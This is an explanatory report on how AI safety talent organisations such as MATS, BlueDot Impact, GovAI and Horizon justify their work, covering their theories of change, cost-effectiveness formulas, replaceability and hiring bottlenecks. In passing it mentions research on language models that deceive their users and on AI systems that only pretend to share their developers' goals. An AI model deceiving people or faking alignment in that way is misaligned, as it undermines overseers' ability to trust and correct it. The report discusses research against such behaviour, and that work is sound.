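# How AI safety talent organisations justify their work: placing people in labs, government and policy roles

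## What talent organisations do and the chain of claims behind them

AI safety talent organisations train people to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, or pay for them to work in places where they might reduce those risks. The risks that concern them include the use of AI to build weapons and the loss of human control over AI systems. Most are nonprofits. MATS runs a research fellowship in Berkeley and London, BlueDot Impact teaches online courses, GovAI hosts policy researchers in London, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service places technologists in the US government. No AI company or government runs these organisations, though MATS draws mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the "frontier labs" that train the most capable models.

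People in the field call this work field-building, and some funders call it capacity-building. Both terms mean enlarging or improving the AI safety workforce rather than doing safety work directly. Some of these organisations do both. GovAI has its own research staff, and MATS counts more than 215 research publications from its programme in four years. But the main case for these organisations rests on what people do after they leave.

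### Theories of change

A theory of change is an organisation's account of how its activities lead, step by step, to the outcome it wants. A charity that hands out malaria nets has a short one: families sleep under the nets, mosquitoes bite them less, and fewer children die. Researchers can check it by comparing villages with and without nets. A talent organisation's theory is longer, and most of its steps depend on decisions other people make years later.

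BlueDot Impact's *Who we are* sets out the organisation's version of this chain of claims. Staff find motivated people and bring them into a course, where they weigh the arguments that a risk matters and get an overview of the field. Staff then connect promising graduates with recruiters at partner organisations. BlueDot concedes that the impact of a course "relies on alumni taking action in the world".

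MATS regards reducing AI risk as the world's most urgent and talent-constrained problem, and its job advert *Impact Analyst* (2026) gives its mission as solving that bottleneck "through training, credentials, and community". In its view, many able physicists, programmers and policy specialists could do safety research but lack a mentor, an income while they retrain, and colleagues who know the field. MATS provides all three and expects its alumni to join existing safety groups, found new ones or do independent research. It treats senior researchers' time as the scarcest input, so it handles housing, offices and project management itself and would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one.

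MATS directs tens of millions of dollars a year towards safety research, but it admits in the same advert that its understanding of its own impact is "still more qualitative than it should be". It wants the new analyst to estimate the value of one more fellow or mentor by their counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme. The MATS website reports that 75% of alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. By the advert's standard, that figure is only a starting point, because it counts where people ended up without estimating how many would have ended up there anyway.

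### Four kinds of programme

Introductory courses require the least of participants. BlueDot Impact's courses are free and online. According to BlueDot, students read for two or three hours a week and then discuss the material for two hours with about eight peers and a facilitator, or cover the same material in five intensive days. The usual starting point, a course on the strategic landscape of AI development, is open to people of any background. BlueDot now also offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave a job and move into the field.

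In mentored research programmes, a fellow spends some months on a project under an experienced researcher, usually aiming to produce a paper. MATS is the best known. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes at least an hour a week with the mentor, further meetings with a research manager, and a funded extension for fellows who show promise; in recent cohorts about 80% of applicants for the extension received it. For summer 2027 MATS offers a stipend of $19,200, free housing and $24,000 of computing time. Pivotal runs a similar but smaller programme in London. SPAR, run by Kairos, is remote and part-time, so participants can work or study alongside it; SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* lists a commitment of 5 to 20 hours a week.

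GovAI's fellowships serve people heading for policy. According to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, research fellows earn £12,000 and spend their first two weeks surveying the field before choosing a question. They might produce a journal article, a white paper or an op-ed. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* describes a parallel stream in which fellows work on practical projects that partner organisations propose. Partners include the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

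Horizon funds people with expertise in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies to work full-time in a federal agency, a congressional office or a think tank in Washington, rather than training them for a later job. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), a notice of the 2027 call, mentions a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, a job advert from early 2026, reports that more than 80 fellows have been in full-time placements since 2022.

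| Programme | Length | Size | Where participants go next |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | 25 to 40 hours | More than 10,000 alumni | Frontier labs, UK AISI, further training |
| MATS | 10 to 12 weeks, with an optional 6 to 12 months more | 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026 | Safety teams at labs, research nonprofits, new organisations |
| SPAR | Three months, part-time | More than 130 projects in spring 2026 | Part-time and full-time safety roles |
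| Pivotal | Nine weeks, with up to six months more | About 25 fellows a cohort | UK AISI, GovAI, other fellowships, PhDs |
| GovAI | Three months | Summer and winter cohorts | Government, labs, think tanks, universities |
| Horizon Fellowship | One to two years | More than 80 placed between 2022 and early 2026 | The placement is itself a policy job |

These programmes are hard to get into, though their published acceptance rates are not directly comparable. Pivotal typically accepts around 3% of applicants. At SPAR in autumn 2025, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects found a mentor, compared with 33% of those who applied to between six and ten. MATS took 15% of 429 applicants in the winter of 2023–24. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026), a directory, cites a more recent estimate of 3 to 10% for the selective full-time programmes as a group. Applicants to the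 empirical track at MATS can face a reasoning test, a coding assessment of three to five hours, and then interviews and work tests that individual mentors set.

Such selection raises the odds that a fellow does good work, but it also picks out the people most likely to have found their way into the field without help, which makes the programme's own contribution harder to see.

### Growth since 2021

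*How did the AI Safety talent pipeline come to work so well?* (Acelas, 2025) divides the background into three phases. Before about 2016, writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the intellectual case for AI safety. Over the next five years or so, their most engaged readers built up organisations and experience. Acelas describes the period from 2022, when public interest in AI surged, as one of "talent conversion", in which an existing community could take in newcomers quickly. He offers this as a simplified story, and it gives no way to separate the programmes' effect from the attraction of the technology itself.

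BlueDot Impact and MATS both began small. BlueDot says its courses grew out of reading groups started in 2021 by a handful of people at Cambridge who wanted to work on AI safety but could find no courses or career path. Full-time students at Stanford started MATS alongside their studies. Ryan Kidd, now the chief executive of MATS, took the first AI Safety Fundamentals course, part of the series that BlueDot later ran, while doing a physics PhD in Queensland. Two research institutes turned him down. He joined the MATS pilot, sent an organiser a document on how to improve the programme, and has helped lead it since late 2022.

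BlueDot had about 2,000 graduates from its AI safety courses by the start of 2024 and now counts more than 10,000 alumni in all. SPAR's spring 2026 round was about 50% larger than the one before. MATS took 63 fellows in winter 2023–24 and roughly twice as many in summer 2026, and it moved to three fellowships a year with its first autumn cohort. It has also begun to employ researchers directly. Larkin lists a MATS residency for up to 30 people a year, lasting up to two years, with salaries of $155,000 to $285,000.

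The careers charity 80,000 Hours puts the number of people working full-time on AI risk at a few dozen in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. Its *AI safety fieldbuilding* also includes an estimate from Kairos and the Berkeley research centre Constellation that programmes will train about 2,000 research fellows in 2026, but only around 300 fellows in all other areas combined. Some of those 2,000 are part-time, and one person may hold two fellowships in a year. Even so, programmes may train more researchers in 2026 than the whole field employed in 2025, though these figures don't show whether there are jobs for them.

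### Who pays

Much of the money for this work comes from Coefficient Giving, its largest philanthropic funder, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Asya Bergal, who works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that the team has 11 staff, about a third of the organisation's grantmaking capacity on AI, and gave away over $150 million in 2025.

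That sum covers more than fellowships. The team's job is to get more talented people working to prevent global catastrophes of any kind, though it now concentrates on AI. Bergal names MATS and BlueDot among the biggest grantees, along with the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports a movement devoted to finding the most effective ways of doing good; Constellation and LISA, which provide shared workspace; Tarbell, which trains journalists; and 80,000 Hours. The money also funds university groups and conferences. Dividing $150 million by the number of fellows would therefore greatly overstate the cost per fellow.

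The concentration of funding also means that two of the fullest published arguments for field-building are not independent of each other. Bergal argues for it partly on the ground that one organiser can bring several others into the field, and 80,000 Hours makes a similar argument. But 80,000 Hours is a grantee of Bergal's team and thanks her for comments on its drafts. These ties don't make the argument wrong, and the people closest to these programmes know the most about them.

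### The five links

Take away the differences between courses, fellowships and placements, and the organisations rely on much the same five claims:

1. The field lacks people, so useful safety work goes undone for want of someone able to do it.
2. The programme changes careers, so participants do something they would not otherwise have done, or do it sooner or better.
3. Participants enter safety roles, meaning jobs meant mainly to reduce the risks from AI, and not capabilities roles, which are meant mainly to make AI more powerful.
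4. Employers let them matter, so their work alters what a lab, an agency or a legislature does.
5. The risk from advanced AI falls as a result.

An invented case shows how much depends on each claim. Nadia is 29 and writes software for a bank in Manchester. She takes a five-week BlueDot course in the evenings. She then applies to six SPAR projects, is accepted onto one, and works on it ten hours a week for three months. She uses that work to support her application to MATS, passes the tests, and spends 12 weeks in Berkeley looking for ways to detect when a language model is deceiving its users. She wins a six-month extension and finishes a paper. A frontier lab then hires her onto a safety team.

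Three organisations can now each record a success. But if the lab had a second candidate who would have done the job just as well, economists would call Nadia replaceable. Her arrival then adds little to the lab, although it may free the runner-up to do something useful elsewhere. If instead she had been reading about AI risk for years and would have reached the same job on her own a year later, the programmes added only a year of her work, rather than a whole career. That year is counted three times if each organisation claims all of it.

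Her job title alone doesn't show that her work will make AI safer. After a year her manager might move her to a project that makes the model more reliable at long tasks, which could count as safety work, product development, or both. If she stays where she is and finds a serious flaw shortly before a launch, somebody above her has to decide whether to delay. If the lab delays, the fix has to work, and a competitor must not release a model with the same flaw in the meantime. For a Horizon fellow, the job title is less of a concern because the placement comes with the fellowship, and more depends on whether the host office listens.

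If each of the five claims has an 80% chance of holding, and they are independent, the whole chain has about a 33% chance of holding (0.8 to the fifth power). In practice each claim holds to a degree, and a one-in-three chance of making a catastrophe less likely could still be well worth the effort. But when a claim fails, the work can also do harm. One way field-building can backfire, according to 80,000 Hours, is that it may encourage people into work with a negative impact. If Nadia ends up making models more powerful faster than anyone makes them safe, the programmes that trained her will have added to the danger they set out to reduce.

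## What one added career is worth

Suppose Nadia's work does make AI safer. The people who trained her might still have achieved more by doing safety research themselves, and the funder who paid for her fellowship might have done more good by supporting an experienced researcher. Supporters of field-building answer with the multiplier argument, the claim that bringing others into a field does more good than spending the same time working in it.

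### The multiplier argument

In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya Bergal compares spending a little time on direct work, meaning safety research or policy, with spending it trying to persuade an equally talented friend to do direct work for life. If the friend agrees, the recruiter gives up a small part of one career and gains the whole of another, almost doubling what the recruiter would have achieved alone.

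Bergal calls this the naive version because it depends on the quality of the recruiter's own work and on whether the recruiter can find people of similar ability and change what they do. A researcher close to an important result gives up more by organising a course than one whose projects are making no progress. And if a year of talks and retreats changes nobody's plans, the year is wasted.

She defends the premise about persuasion with surveys and career histories. She relies on judgement, formed partly in her job, to value the recruiter's own work, and she admits that she has no "rigorous method" for comparing the two uses of a person's time. In 2021 she split her week between grants for technical research and grants for capacity-building, then moved to capacity-building full-time because she thought that team did several times as much good, perhaps ten times. She now sees much better opportunities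 in technical research than she did then.

Even so, she believes that many of the marginal hires at safety organisations, the people who get the last few jobs on offer, could found a field-building organisation or help set its strategy as early employees, and would do more good there. The employers she lists include GovAI, UK AISI, Anthropic's safety teams and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does technical safety research.

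Bergal put this claim to Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, who was more guarded. He didn't know how many of those hires had the ability, but thought that any who did "should strongly consider" using it. He described MATS and Redwood as two philosophies of how to get more technical research done, and found it very unclear which was better, though he thought MATS was at least competitive. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agreed that the field does too little capacity-building, but he emphasised researchers giving some of their own time to it. Researchers can do this without choosing between the two careers, for example by taking on two students for a summer.

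80,000 Hours estimates the value of this work using BlueDot Impact as an example. It says BlueDot had reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full-time in AI safety. If the courses made each of those nearly 1,000 people only about 10% more likely to join the field, that amounts to nearly 100 careers from a team of seven, or about 14 per employee. The 10% is an assumption chosen for illustration. The calculation also makes no allowance for other people who might have taken those jobs.

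### Replaceability

The lab that hired Nadia may have had a runner-up who was nearly as good. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Replaceability* (2022) uses an example from the careers writer Benjamin Todd. If a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations had turned the job down, someone else would probably have taken it and saved most of the same patients.

Let d be the share of a person's output that the next-best hire would not have supplied. If Nadia finds ten serious flaws a year and the runner-up would have found seven, d is 0.3. d would be 0 if the runner-up were just as good, and 1 if the lab would have left the post empty.

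A runner-up who takes another safety job may displace a third candidate, who then displaces a fourth. If the number of jobs is fixed, the field gains Nadia and loses whoever comes last in that chain. If that person would have found only four flaws a year, the field gains six, and d is 0.6. If an employer likes both finalists and creates a second post, nobody drops out and d is close to 1. The value of d depends on how steeply ability falls off among candidates and on whether employers can add posts.

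80,000 Hours gives a reason to expect the value of one added career to be fairly high. Some safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants, but it says few of them have what the employer wants, and those few tend to receive several offers. The best candidate is therefore often much stronger than the second-best, and some organisations struggle to fill senior posts at all.

Replaceability weakens the multiplier argument less than it seems to, because the recruiter is replaceable too. If a Redwood researcher has a d of 0.3, Redwood loses only 30% of her output when she leaves to run a fellowship. If her recruits take jobs with the same d, the factor cancels out, and her move is a net gain as long as it adds more than one career. For a funder, the factor doesn't cancel out, because a grant costs the same whatever the value of d. A low d therefore means that each dollar adds less research.

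Hardly anyone has tried to measure what one added career is worth. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 programmes and set two conditions for counting a placement as growth in the field: the person would not otherwise have got there, and nobody equally good would have filled the role. None of the 17 had published anything on the second condition. The closest evidence she found was a remark by 80,000 Hours that in 15 of its headhunting placements, employers hired someone they "weren't otherwise exploring". That shows the candidates were new to the employers, but not how good the alternative hires would have been. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they hire someone, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if the successful candidate had never applied.

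### A formula for added years

A simple formula combines these ideas:

Net added years per participant = (p1 − p0) × Y × d + p0 × t × d

- p1 is the chance that a participant does safety work after the programme.
- p0 is the chance that the same person would have done safety work without it.
- Y is the number of years that a participant works in the field.
- t is the time gained, in years, by people who would have entered anyway.
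- d is the share of their output that the next-best hire would not have supplied.

The part before the plus sign covers people the programme brings into the field, and the part after it covers people who were coming anyway but arrive sooner. Julian Hazell, who works on AI policy at Coefficient Giving, is in the second group by his own account. Bergal quotes him as saying he would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway, but that a grant and the GovAI fellowship made him useful much faster.

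In an invented example, a fellowship takes 100 participants at $50,000 each, for a total of $5 million. Afterwards 80 of them enter safety work and stay for five years. On a naive count, the programme produces 400 years of work at $12,500 a year.

Now suppose that 55 of the 80 would have entered without the fellowship, and that it brought them in six months sooner. The other 25 contribute 125 years and the 55 early arrivals contribute 27.5, for a total of 152.5. If d is 0.3, employers would have got 70% of this work from other people, which leaves about 46 years at roughly $109,000 each. Each year now costs almost nine times as much, although the programme's placement rate is still 80%.

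| Assumptions | Net added years | Cost per added year |
|---|---|---|
| Naive count | 400 | $12,500 |
| p0 = 0.55, Y = 5, t = 0.5, d = 0.3 | 46 | $109,000 |
| The same, but d = 0.6 | 92 | $55,000 |
| The same, but Y = 2 | 23 | $215,000 |
| The same, but p0 = 0.75 | 19 | $267,000 |

The bottom row describes a programme that picks people who were nearly certain to enter the field. It brings in only five new people, and most of its value comes from getting people in sooner. This matters for MATS because its chief executive, Ryan Kidd, wrote in reply to Thomas-Walters that its main goal is to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, rather than to be the sole reason someone hires them. That is a reasonable goal, but a programme with a high p0 has to save people a lot of time to make up for it. With p0 at 0.75, the invented fellowship would have to save each early arrival 1.7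 years, instead of six months, to get back to 46 added years.

Some people doubt that new researchers have many useful years ahead of them. A reader of Bergal's post guessed that perhaps half of those who start in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at AI research, and so would put less effort into the earliest stages of recruitment. A reply pointed out that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. Both could be right. If Y falls to two years, the invented fellowship still adds 23 years of work, but speed then accounts for more than a third of the total.

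### Costs and benefits outside the formula

The formula uses averages, but the people in a cohort differ enormously. A commenter who works with ML4Good, which runs AI safety training programmes, told Thomas-Walters that the best three participants in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined, though he offered this only as a rough impression. When another commenter asked about the same kind of imbalance, Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to have found a safety job without help. If she is right, multiplying an average p0 by an average output overstates what a programme adds, because the programme makes the least difference to its most productive alumni.

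The estimate also leaves out mentors' time. Suppose each of the 100 fellows takes up three hours of a senior researcher's week for 12 weeks. That comes to 3,600 hours, or 1.8 working years, which is small compared with 46 added years. But if a senior researcher's year is worth ten of a newcomer's, the mentoring uses up the equivalent of 18 newcomer years, which is nearly everything the programme adds when p0 is 0.75. The net loss is smaller than this because fellows run experiments that the mentors wanted done.

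Participants also give something up, and the formula values it at zero. One reader asked Bergal why someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should move to AI safety, and said that dozens of people in such positions seemed to feel pressure to do so. The formula also assigns no negative value to a participant who ends up making AI more powerful.

Counting only added careers also leaves out a benefit to employers, who can spend less time on hiring if they trust a fellowship's selection. Thomas-Walters accepts this as a real service, which a programme could provide even if it never changed who ended up in the field.

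### Founders

A person who founds an organisation isn't filling a vacancy, so there is no runner-up in the usual sense. Without the founder, the organisation's jobs might not exist, so d could be close to 1.

Apollo Research is the usual example. Its founder, Marius Hobbhahn, paused a PhD to join MATS in early 2023. He came to think that the biggest problem was AI systems that only pretend to share their developers' goals, and that nobody was building tests for it. He told Bergal that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", where he had time to develop a research plan, run experiments and find his first colleagues. Jesse Hoogland, of the research group Timaeus, made a smaller claim, quoted in Kidd's reply to Thomas-Walters. He thinks something like his group's research agenda would probably have come about anyway, but MATS brought it forward by more than a year. Hobbhahn's case raises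 p1 − p0 in the formula, while Hoogland's raises t.

Founders also create jobs for others. Suppose one of the invented fellowship's 100 participants starts a group that employs ten people for four years, half of whom would otherwise have worked outside AI safety. This adds 20 years of work, nearly half as much as the 46 from the whole cohort. Kidd makes a similar argument in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), saying that good founders and field-builders have multiplier effects and that the field gives them too little status. He warns that the essay contains "hot takes with less substantiation than I'd like", and that he has a conflict of interest as a founder and field-builder.

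The argument needs some discounting. Hobbhahn also credits an earlier personal grant, people in the San Francisco Bay Area who encouraged him to try, and the philanthropists who provided Apollo's starting capital. If Apollo needed all of them, adding up the credit each could claim would count Apollo several times, as with Nadia's extra year. A new organisation may also hire people away from older ones and compete with them for the same grants. Somebody else might have noticed the same gap a year later, in which case the founder's d starts near 1 and falls with time.

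### The Center for AI Safety's models

In 2023, analysts working for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, did a much more elaborate version of this calculation. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers the part on students. Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The research topic must matter as much as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop people from fooling AI models with specially crafted inputs.

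The analysts convert other kinds of work into this unit with weights. A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of one. For each year, they multiply a participant's weights for role, ability, topic and productivity by the chance that the person is still in AI research. They discount later years and add up the results over 60 years. They do the same for a world without the programme. The difference between the two totals is the benefit, which they divide by the cost.

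The simplest example has ten undergraduates and a budget of $200,000. Each student has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and those who do would work from two years after the programme begins until year 60. The programme moves their research from a topic with no bearing on safety to adversarial robustness. Each student then adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, the group adds 11.6, and the programme produces 58 QARYs per million dollars.

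In the full model, the analysts treat research done a year from now as worth 20% less than research done today, reasoning that early researchers have an outsized influence on a young field. At that rate, even an endless career is worth only five years of research done today. Discounting, together with allowances for lower productivity and for people leaving AI research, cuts the estimate for undergraduate stipends from 18,000 QARYs per million dollars to 340.

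| Programme | Cost | Added QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Comparison: one top scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a leading university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Comparison: one top PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Summer course in machine learning safety | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
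| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |

The two comparison rows show what a funder could get by paying researchers directly. One year of a single scientist's work yields 84 QARYs because the analysts assume the scientist is ten times as able as the average, works on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, and would otherwise have done nothing useful for safety. A QARY is therefore far smaller than a year of a good safety researcher's time, so these figures are not comparable with the added years in the fellowship example.

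The analysts describe their inputs as "first-pass guesses", and most came second-hand after "a short moment of thought". The Atlas Fellowship's organisers were too busy to discuss their programme's numbers. Opinions about which research topics matter have an even larger effect, and two plausible views can produce results that differ by a factor of a thousand. The model also covers only technical research, so it would assign no value to a Horizon fellow's work rewriting an AI bill in the Senate. It compares each participant's career with and without the programme but deducts nothing for candidates who lose a job to that participant, which amounts to setting d at 1.

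These models are now mainly of historical interest. CAIS had already closed its summer course when the estimates came out, and nobody appears to have published an updated version. A reader asked under the post whether CAIS had changed its spending because of the results or still used the approach, but got no reply.

### The cost of a new researcher at AI Safety Camp

A simpler estimate uses better data. AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams that work on a project with a mentor for a few weeks. Its organisers commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to assess it. In the resulting report, *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) looked up the careers of 101 people from three past camps. Of these, 21 had published on AI or AI safety since the camp but not before it. After excluding those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields,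 they were left with eight people whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

From this, Arb estimated that 5 to 10% of participants become safety researchers who would not otherwise have done so. With about 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, each new researcher costs between $6,000 and $60,000, and the middle of Arb's range is $12,000 to $30,000. Arb's directors had attended the camp, a conflict of interest that the assessment discloses.

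If such a researcher stays for five years, the middle range is $2,400 to $6,000 per added year. A d of 0.3 raises it to between $8,000 and $20,000, still far below the invented fellowship's $109,000. The camp spends at most $3,000 on each participant, so its cost per added year can stay low even if it changes few careers. But Holton and Yagudin could not judge how good the new researchers' work was, and their figure excludes any later fellowships or grants the same people needed before they could get a job.

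They also compared the camp with paying for research directly. They put the cost of creating a new researcher at roughly $40,000 and, based on one fund's grants, the cost of supporting an existing one at about $80,000 a year. They tentatively preferred creating new researchers, especially if companies or governments then pay the salaries. But they wrote that producing more researchers will not advance the field if it is short of money rather than people.

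Few other programmes have published comparable figures. Thomas-Walters found that only one of the 17 in her audit gave a full cost per outcome, though ML4Good responded to her post by releasing an assessment that it says includes one. According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but kept the results private. Another commenter wanted Coefficient Giving to publish its estimates for every grant above $10 million, arguing that even rough calculations would be much better than nothing.

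## Whether trained people are what the field lacks

Adding a person to the field does little good if no employer can use them. METR is a nonprofit that tests what new AI models can do. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider in August 2026 that the biggest limit on AI safety research was people, not money. According to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview, METR had 35 staff and offered salaries of up to $503,000. Barnes wanted a team many times larger and said she could raise the money for it.

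But jobs in the field also attract many applicants. One organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. With so many people already applying, the field may not need programmes to produce more candidates.

### Hundreds of applicants and unfilled jobs

A field can attract many applicants and still be short of people to hire if, as 80,000 Hours argues, few applicants have what employers want. Suppose ten safety organisations each advertise one research post, and the same 400 people apply to all ten. If only six of them can run a project without close supervision, four posts stay empty, and the other 394 people conclude that the field doesn't need them. Another 100 applicants, qualified at the same rate, would fill one or two more posts. A programme could fill all four empty posts by finding four people who narrowly miss the standard and helping them reach it.

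The shortage also varies by job. The think tank IAPS received thousands of applications for one round of its three-month policy fellowship, but heard from only a few qualified people when it advertised for someone to help run it.

Employers may cause some of the shortage themselves. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates a round who looked ready to advance. A senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Some employers would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person, and if that caution is the main problem, training more people only adds to the number of applicants. The caution has some basis, though, because one organisation found that applicants with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials.

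### What employers told MATS

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman carried out 23 interviews for MATS Research, which published the results as *AI safety talent needs in 2026*. He spoke to hiring managers, research leads, founders and funders at labs, nonprofits, safety companies, think tanks and government bodies. Most of the interviews concerned technical research.

Technical organisations were short of senior people who could supervise others. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality of the work drops, so even an organisation with funding may have to turn away a promising newcomer and look instead for people who can work independently from the start. Employers give the most weight to having worked with a candidate or to a trusted colleague's recommendation, and less to degrees, interviews and even publications.

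A fellowship can supply that kind of evidence, because a mentor who has worked with someone for three months can vouch for them. Some employers thought three months was too short to tell whether a researcher could do well independently or only under close guidance. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many people but produce less research.

MATS sorts people into types. "Iterators" run experiments quickly within an existing line of research, "Connectors" come up with new lines of research, and "Amplifiers" manage people and projects so that others get more done. Employers mostly wanted Iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over routine experiments. Employers found that the hardest skill to develop in people was research taste, the ability to spot a promising direction,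 choose a project of manageable size and set priorities without constant guidance.

Employers hiring for policy jobs looked for government experience. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. Employers thought people learn these things by working in government offices, which favours placements such as Horizon's over courses.

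The interviews give a useful but rough picture of what employers believe. MATS calls the result a synthesis of impressions and doesn't say how many of the 23 people held each view. The findings on policy rest on fewer interviews. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and it has a stake in the answer because it promotes to employers the kind of extended trial they said they needed. When a reader asked how well its similar 2024 report had held up, MATS had not formally checked but replied that past predictions seemed "directionally correct".

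If the field is short of supervision, fellowships use up some of the little there is. The summer 2026 MATS programme had 100 mentors for 120 fellows. Suppose a field has 100 supervisors with three juniors each, and 5% of the juniors become supervisors every year. Those 15 people free up 15 junior places and create 45 more, so there are 60 openings a year. A programme that trains 500 newcomers a year would leave most of them without a supervisor. Doubling the share of juniors who become supervisors would double the openings.

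### Rival explanations

People who think the field lacks something disagree about what it lacks, and each answer calls for a different kind of programme.

| What is scarce | What a programme should do |
|---|---|
| Researchers who need little supervision | Run longer fellowships, with more practice in choosing projects |
| Organisations that can employ people | Help small teams form, and pay them for a first year |
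| Generalists | Let people prove themselves by running events, projects and teams |
| Managers and founders | Recruit experienced people from other industries |
| Money | Train fewer people and help raise funds for jobs |
| Willingness to take a risk on a candidate | Give employers evaluations they can compare |

Marius Hobbhahn argued for more organisations in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), soon after he founded Apollo Research. He guessed that the field had between two and 20 times as many people who could do the work as jobs for them. The lower figure covered people who could contribute within a month of starting, and the higher one included those who would need up to six months and a decent mentor. He based this on Apollo's applicants and on people he had seen labs and training programmes reject. He had no solid method, and he admitted that founding an organisation had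 biased him.

Hobbhahn wanted funders to offer groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 each for a year of research. Critics told him that the real shortage was of mentors. He replied that many capable mentors worked at large labs, where they had little reason to take on newcomers, and that junior people could learn to lead on the job. He thought little would be lost even if more than half of the new organisations failed, because many of their staff would otherwise not have worked on safety.

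Hobbhahn in 2023 and the employers MATS interviewed in 2025 describe a similar pool of rejected applicants, but disagree about whether those applicants are good enough. Hobbhahn would accept someone who needs six months to become useful, as employers in most industries do. The employers felt they couldn't spare the supervision that person would need. New organisations help only if Hobbhahn is right that fairly junior people can supervise each other well enough to produce worthwhile research.

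He also wrote that he had stopped worrying about operations, because plenty of good people wanted those jobs. In April 2026 Kairos, which runs SPAR, and the research centre Constellation argued that the tightest shortage was of generalists, meaning programme managers, chiefs of staff and others who run projects and organisations. In their experience, a research post attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research post attracts zero to five, even when hundreds apply. They expected about 300 fellows outside research in 2026, but that number includes trainee journalists and Horizon's policy fellows, and they estimated that existing programmes lead to only five to ten hires of field-building generalists a year.

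Part of the disagreement with Hobbhahn is about which jobs count. Kairos and Constellation accept that an accountant or a lawyer can usually do the job without a background in AI safety. They struggle to find people who know the field well enough to tell which projects deserve attention. Their evidence is mostly anecdotal, and they presented it while announcing their own remedy, the Generator Residency. In the residency, 15 to 30 people spend three months designing and running projects. By November, according to Larkin, it had produced two new programmes, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals and an intensive in Washington for technical people moving into policy. The organisers hoped that most residents who wanted a job would have one within 12 months, so the result won't be known until August 2027.

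A communications worker who would like to join the field doubted that demand for generalists is huge. If it were, they argued, nobody would have to do months of unpaid work to get hired, and the field should say that it lacks *highly skilled* generalists. On this account, generalists are in the same position as researchers, with many applicants but few whom employers trust.

80,000 Hours says the field also lacks managers. It has many people early in their careers and few seasoned managers, so experienced staff end up managing whether or not they are suited to it. Other industries have plenty of managers, but those who try to move into AI safety report that organisations struggle to interpret their experience. One person with about 15 years in digital products found that organisations could not think of a way to use that experience. A course in AI safety wouldn't solve this problem unless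 employers also learned to assess such people.

New laws could also create a shortage of auditors. A proposal in Massachusetts would give independent auditors early access to frontier models and the power to question their developers. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that too few people have the skills to staff such a system, and that training them may take longer than many realise. A programme that starts training auditors only after the law passes will probably be late.

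### More money from Anthropic staff

Money was a plausible bottleneck in 2023. Hobbhahn thought the field was underfunded, partly because of the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By late November 2026 Anthropic had gone public, and some people in the field expect its staff to donate part of their new wealth to AI safety.

More donations would let employers add posts, so a trained newcomer would be less likely to displace someone almost as good. They would also make founders, supervisors and grantmakers scarcer relative to the money available. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team already gives away about $14 million a year per staff member. Kairos and Constellation think a shortage of people who can spend money well already holds funders back. On this view, programmes should train people to start and run projects before the donations arrive, because the training takes time.

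The donations may not last. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asks how likely the frontier labs are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects the field's other large donors also have much of their wealth tied to AI. If so, a crash would hit most of them at once, and programmes that had grown on Anthropic money would be sending graduates into a shrinking job market. Another comment was that a crash might matter less than it seems, because safety funding would be worth much less then anyway.

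### If AI can do the research

A shortage of researchers matters less if AI can do their work. The employers MATS interviewed expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years. They found that senior engineers get far more out of AI coding tools than juniors. A senior engineer notices when the AI has designed something badly and tells it what to fix, while a junior often accepts the code as it is.

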